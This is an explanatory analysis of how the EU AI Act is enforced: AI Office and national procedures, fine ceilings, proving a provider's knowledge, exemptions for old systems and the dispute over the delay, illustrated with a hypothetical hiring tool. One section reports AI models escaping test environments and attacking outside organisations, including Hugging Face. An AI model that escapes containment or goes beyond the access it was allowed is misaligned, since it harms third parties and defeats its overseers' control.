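Suppose a Munich software group with an annual turnover of €2 billion launches a screening tool in 2028, built on its own general-purpose model. A signed test report from March shows that the tool wrongly rejects 14% of qualified applicants with long career gaps, compared with 8% of all qualified applicants. The manual states only that the tool "may be less accurate for some users". Because the group made both the model and the tool, the AI Office handles the case under Articles 75a to 75d.

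Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, such as a rejected applicant, can complain under Article 85. The AI Office has an online tool for complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office must take each complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The AI Office can also act on its own initiative or at a national authority's request.

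The AI Office then asks the group for its test reports, either by "simple request" or by formal decision. The group may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the request comes by formal decision, the group must answer fully and truthfully. The AI Office can also order the group to preserve data and documents, which matters if engineers discussed the career-gap problem in messages that the group would otherwise delete.

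If the AI Office has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it can open a formal investigation. At a company in Munich, for example, AI Office officials can enter the offices, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain documents. Where German law requires a court's permission for the inspection, the judge may check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not decide whether it is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

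If the group prefers to settle, it can offer commitments under Article 75b, such as adding the 14% figure to the manual and sending the new version to every customer within 30 days. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and close the case. They could go further than the Act, since Article 13 does not expressly require a provider to send revised instructions to existing customers. The AI Office can reopen the case if the group breaks its commitments, the facts change materially, or the group supplied misleading information.

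If there is no settlement, the AI Office sends the group its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The group can see the file, within limits that protect other companies' secrets. In its final decision, the AI Office can find a breach, order the group to correct the manual by a set date and fine it. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, with the company's name, so other employers would learn that the manual was inadequate.

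As a last resort, the AI Office can restrict the tool or have it withdrawn from the market. The Office must first notify the national authority for each market concerned. Withdrawal would probably be disproportionate for one missing figure, but it might be proportionate if the group refused for months to warn its customers.

### How national authorities proceed

The French authority would follow a different procedure with the Lyon company. Under Article 79, it evaluates a system when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, including a risk to fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Sector laws can shorten that deadline.

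If the Lyon company does nothing, the authority can ban the tool in France and must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate measures too. If one does object, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide whether the ban is justified.

Article 83 provides a shorter procedure for formal breaches, including when "technical documentation is not available". It does not mention instructions for use, or documentation that leaves out a serious weakness. An authority can therefore act quickly when documentation is missing, but has to evaluate the system itself to deal with misleading instructions.

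Under Article 82, an authority can require changes to a high-risk system that still presents a risk, even if the system complies with the Act and its limitations are honestly disclosed. For example, a manual that openly gave a 40% rate of wrongful rejections for people with career gaps might satisfy Article 13, but an authority might still require the tool to be fixed.

### When the complaint is about a model

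Article 89(2) gives downstream providers, including the Lyon company but not the supermarket chain, their own right to complain about the language model underneath their tools. They must identify the developer's contact point, the facts and the provisions they think the developer has broken.

The Commission can then request the documentation that Article 53 requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights and source code, including any access the developer's own employees have, and can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests. It can appoint outside experts, and must consider any contracts they have had with the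 developer over at least the previous 12 months.

The developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the proceedings and the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must let that provider comment before adopting a decision to close them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, but only where there is a risk of serious damage, which minor omissions such as a few missing dates on CVs are unlikely to pose.

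### The fines

EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fines. For large companies, the maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Ceiling | With €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million |
| Most duties of providers and deployers, including documentation, instructions, notices and labels | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |
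| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €60 million |

The Munich group's vague manual falls under the 3% ceiling. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99* shows that this ceiling covers the general duties of high-risk providers, including the requirements on technical documentation and instructions. EdLaw's *Remedies and penalties* sets out that the 1% fine concerns only what a company tells authorities and notified bodies in reply to a request, whereas misleading a customer breaches Article 13.

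The AI Office can also impose daily penalties to force a company to answer a request or obey a decision. The maximum is 5% of average daily income or turnover, although the clause is so badly drafted that it could also mean 5% of annual turnover per day. For a group with annual turnover of €2 billion, the sensible reading gives a maximum of about €274,000 a day (€2 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05). The other reading gives €100 million a day, which courts are unlikely to accept.

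For small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000 for a misleading manual. That is reasonable for a company that made a mistake, but the ceiling doesn't reflect how many people a system affects, and a start-up's hiring tool can reject as many people as a multinational's.

The gap between 3% and 1% creates an incentive to hide evidence. If the Munich group hands over the March report, it risks a €60 million fine. If it hides the report and the AI Office finds out, it risks €80 million, assuming that the two fines add up. Hiding the report would then cost less on average if the chance of discovery was below 75% (60 ÷ 80). This calculation uses the maximum fines and assumes that the breach would otherwise stay secret. In practice, authorities also consider how far a company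 cooperated, and concealment could ruin the group's reputation with employers. A 3% ceiling for both breaches would weaken the incentive but not remove it, because hiding the report would still cost less on average below a 50% chance of discovery (60 ÷ 120).

For models, a developer that supplies misleading information faces the same 3% ceiling on fines as one that breaks its documentation duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. But the Commission can fine a model developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It must also consider commitments made under a code of practice, so signing the Code could reduce a fine.

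The list of breaches with a 3% ceiling on fines omits some duties, including those on AI literacy and the right to an explanation in Article 86. National law determines the consequences for most companies that ignore these duties, but the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision.

### Proving that a company knew

In the Munich case, an official can find the proof by comparing the March test report with the manual, since Annex IV requires test reports to be signed and dated. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises model developers to check that their compliance documents are complete, up to date and "internally consistent". A hiring company would be wise to do the same, since an authority could easily find a contradiction between two of its documents and use it as evidence.

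If an engineer noticed the problem but nobody wrote it up, the AI Office would have to look for it in bug reports, messages and customers' complaints, or ask staff during an inspection. Deployers might help, because Article 26 requires them to report certain risks to the provider and the authority. Former employees might also help, because EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the Act, and the AI Office has a confidential reporting tool for them.

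An authority could also test the tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 14% and 8% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 430 qualified applicants with long career gaps and 430 without. Someone would have to collect those CVs and judge which applicants were qualified. Even then, the test would show that the weakness exists but not that the group knew about it.

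The authority often does not have to prove that the provider knew about a limitation. Article 13 requires providers to warn of foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks, so it can be enough to show that a competent provider would have tested how the system handles career gaps. Knowledge matters more when one company takes over a system from another, because Article 25(2) mentions only "known limitations and failure modes". A model developer can be fined for negligence alone.

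Careful testing creates evidence that can be used against a company, so companies that test little have an advantage. The Act limits this advantage by requiring providers to test their systems and document the tests. A hiring-tool provider with no test reports would breach Articles 9 and 11, whatever it knew. The harder case is a provider that produces hundreds of pages of test reports but never tests the tool on the group of applicants most likely to reveal problems.

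### Old systems that keep changing

These powers are of little help if the documentation duties do not cover the system. Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start to apply, which for hiring tools is 2 December 2027, unless the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs have not changed, but private employers' systems have no final deadline. A ranking tool put on the market before the start date in 2027 would therefore need proper instructions by August 2030 if it was intended for a job centre, but might never need them if it was intended for a supermarket.

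"Significant" is hard to apply to software that changes all the time. A recital from the original Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which depends on whether the change was foreseen in the initial conformity assessment. But an old hiring tool never had a conformity assessment, so one could argue that every later change was unforeseen, or that the definition cannot work for old systems at all. It is more practical to ask whether the change would affect compliance with requirements such as accuracy.

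Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus gives two inconsistent tests for when old systems lose their exemption. It first states that they stay exempt as long as their design "remains unchanged", then that a "significant change" ends the exemption. Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would end the exemption under the first test but not under the second. The second test should prevail because it matches the wording of the article.

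Suppose a tool from 2027 is retrained every three months, and each retraining changes the outcome for 3% of applicants. No single update looks significant compared with the previous version. But after twelve updates over three years, the tool would treat about 31% of applicants differently from the original (1 − 0.97¹²), if no outcome changed back. The Act does not specify which version to compare against. Article 111(2) refers to "changes" in the plural and counts them from the start date, which supports adding them up. Otherwise a provider could replace the whole tool in small steps without losing the exemption.

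Replacing the underlying language model in one step should more clearly count as a change in design, even if the screen looks the same. If the Lyon company switched to another developer's model, the tool's errors could change completely, and its old test results would be of little use. It is more doubtful whether a developer's routine update to the same model counts, particularly if the Lyon company did not ask for it and learned of it only afterwards.

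Authorities will also struggle to prove what changed. An official comparing a tool's 2031 version with its 2027 version would need a description of the older one, but the Act did not require the provider to keep a technical file on it. The Commission has to write guidelines on substantial modification. They would be most useful if they stated how much a system's results may drift before the exemption ends, and who has to prove the drift.

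### Authorities and staff

The Future of Privacy Forum counted five of the 27 member states as having a finally notified contact point. That count does not measure their capacity to enforce the rules. A country could have notified a contact point without employing anyone who can test a hiring tool, or could have a competent authority that was missing from the list. When enforcement began in August, the Commission did not say how many authorities were working. It said only that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating authorities properly and giving them adequate resources.

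The AI Office has been operating for longer but is small for its task. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its full powers began. Besides models, it now supervises the additional systems in Article 75. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to give the Office adequate resources and lets it recover the costs of its work on a breach from the company responsible. The Office can also call on outside experts, including a 60-member scientific panel.

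According to recital 32 of the Digital Omnibus, Commission officials who obtain information under the Digital Services Act may use it to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse. If officials checking a very large platform found that its chatbot gave false medical advice, the AI Office might have to request the same documents again.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

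On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests were the Commission's first regulatory step under the Act and came soon after it gained its powers.

The most serious cases concern Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, and that the Office found them insufficient and then sent formal requests.

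On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So by 6 December the Commission had neither opened formal proceedings against the two companies nor fined them.

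Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The lawyers' argument is strongest if customers could not yet use the model. If the company had already released it, the words "prior to" in the exclusion would not fit. The exclusion also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real organisations. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system, so it does not fit an accidental escape well. Reading the exclusion broadly would leave a large gap, because a dangerous model can do harm before its release, but reading it narrowly could make companies answer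 to the AI Office for every failed experiment.

The timing of the incidents may also matter, because the power to fine model developers began on 2 August. Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies, so they happened before the power began. The duty to assess systemic risks had applied since August 2025, but the companies could argue that the Commission cannot punish earlier conduct under a later power. The Commission would have a stronger case if the failure in risk assessment continued after 2 August, or if a company gave an incomplete answer to the October requests.

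The requests that Constantin describes concern security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office has to read documentation to assess all three, and it evidently wanted more than it first received. But nothing in the reports suggests that it asked whether the two developers had given companies like the Lyon firm a good understanding of their models' weaknesses, as Article 53(1)(b) requires.

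That order of priorities was expected. Shortly before enforcement began, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the AI Office would probably start with issues such as safety and security. An agent that hacks other organisations is a more urgent problem than vague documentation. Training-content summaries offer a simpler documentation case, because the AI Office could check them without inspecting premises or testing a model. The Act requires model developers to publish these summaries, and Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions.

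Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the AI Office's first months of enforcement will help determine whether developers take the code of practice for general-purpose models seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture. If the office pursues only spectacular incidents, developers could reasonably conclude that nobody will check what they tell their customers.

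### The dispute over the delay

Authorities cannot enforce the documentation duties for hiring tools and other high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The legislators' main reasons for the delay were late standards, missing guidance, slow national preparations and higher costs. The European Commission also says that consultations throughout 2025 revealed problems with implementation.

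These reasons have some merit. Without a standard, a provider might pay for tests that the final standard later made useless. A country without an authority could not have enforced the rules in August 2026, so companies in countries with active authorities would have faced checks that competitors elsewhere did not.

The member states missed their deadline for designating authorities, and their governments then voted in the Council to postpone the rules, partly because the authorities were not ready. The applicants and borrowers whom the rules protect had no part in that failure but bear much of the resulting harm. Recital 47 notes that the EU's data-protection authorities delivered a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026, but the recitals do not address any objection to the new dates.

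The exemption for old systems makes the delay worse for fundamental rights than it looks. Under the original date, a hiring tool launched in October 2026 would have needed full documentation from the start. Now that tool, like others launched during the sixteen-month delay, may never need any under the high-risk rules.

The delay also affects data protection enforcement. An authority investigating an automated rejection under the GDPR can already demand information, but it cannot count on the company having the test reports and instructions that the AI Act would have required. It may have to work out the tool's weaknesses from whatever records the company kept.

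The legislators could have postponed less by requiring providers to disclose, from August 2026, the serious failures they already knew about, while leaving the full technical file and conformity assessment until later. A company that already knows its hiring tool rejects too many people with career gaps does not need a European standard to tell its customers. Providers could object that the duties belong together because Article 13 relies on the accuracy tests and risk management that other articles require, but that is true only of a complete set of instructions.

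A final deadline for private companies' old systems would have dealt with the longer-lasting problem. Public authorities and their suppliers have until August 2030, which gives them time to test and document their systems without switching them off. Applying the same deadline to private employers' systems would have cost providers some money, but they would have had nearly three years from the new start date to prepare.
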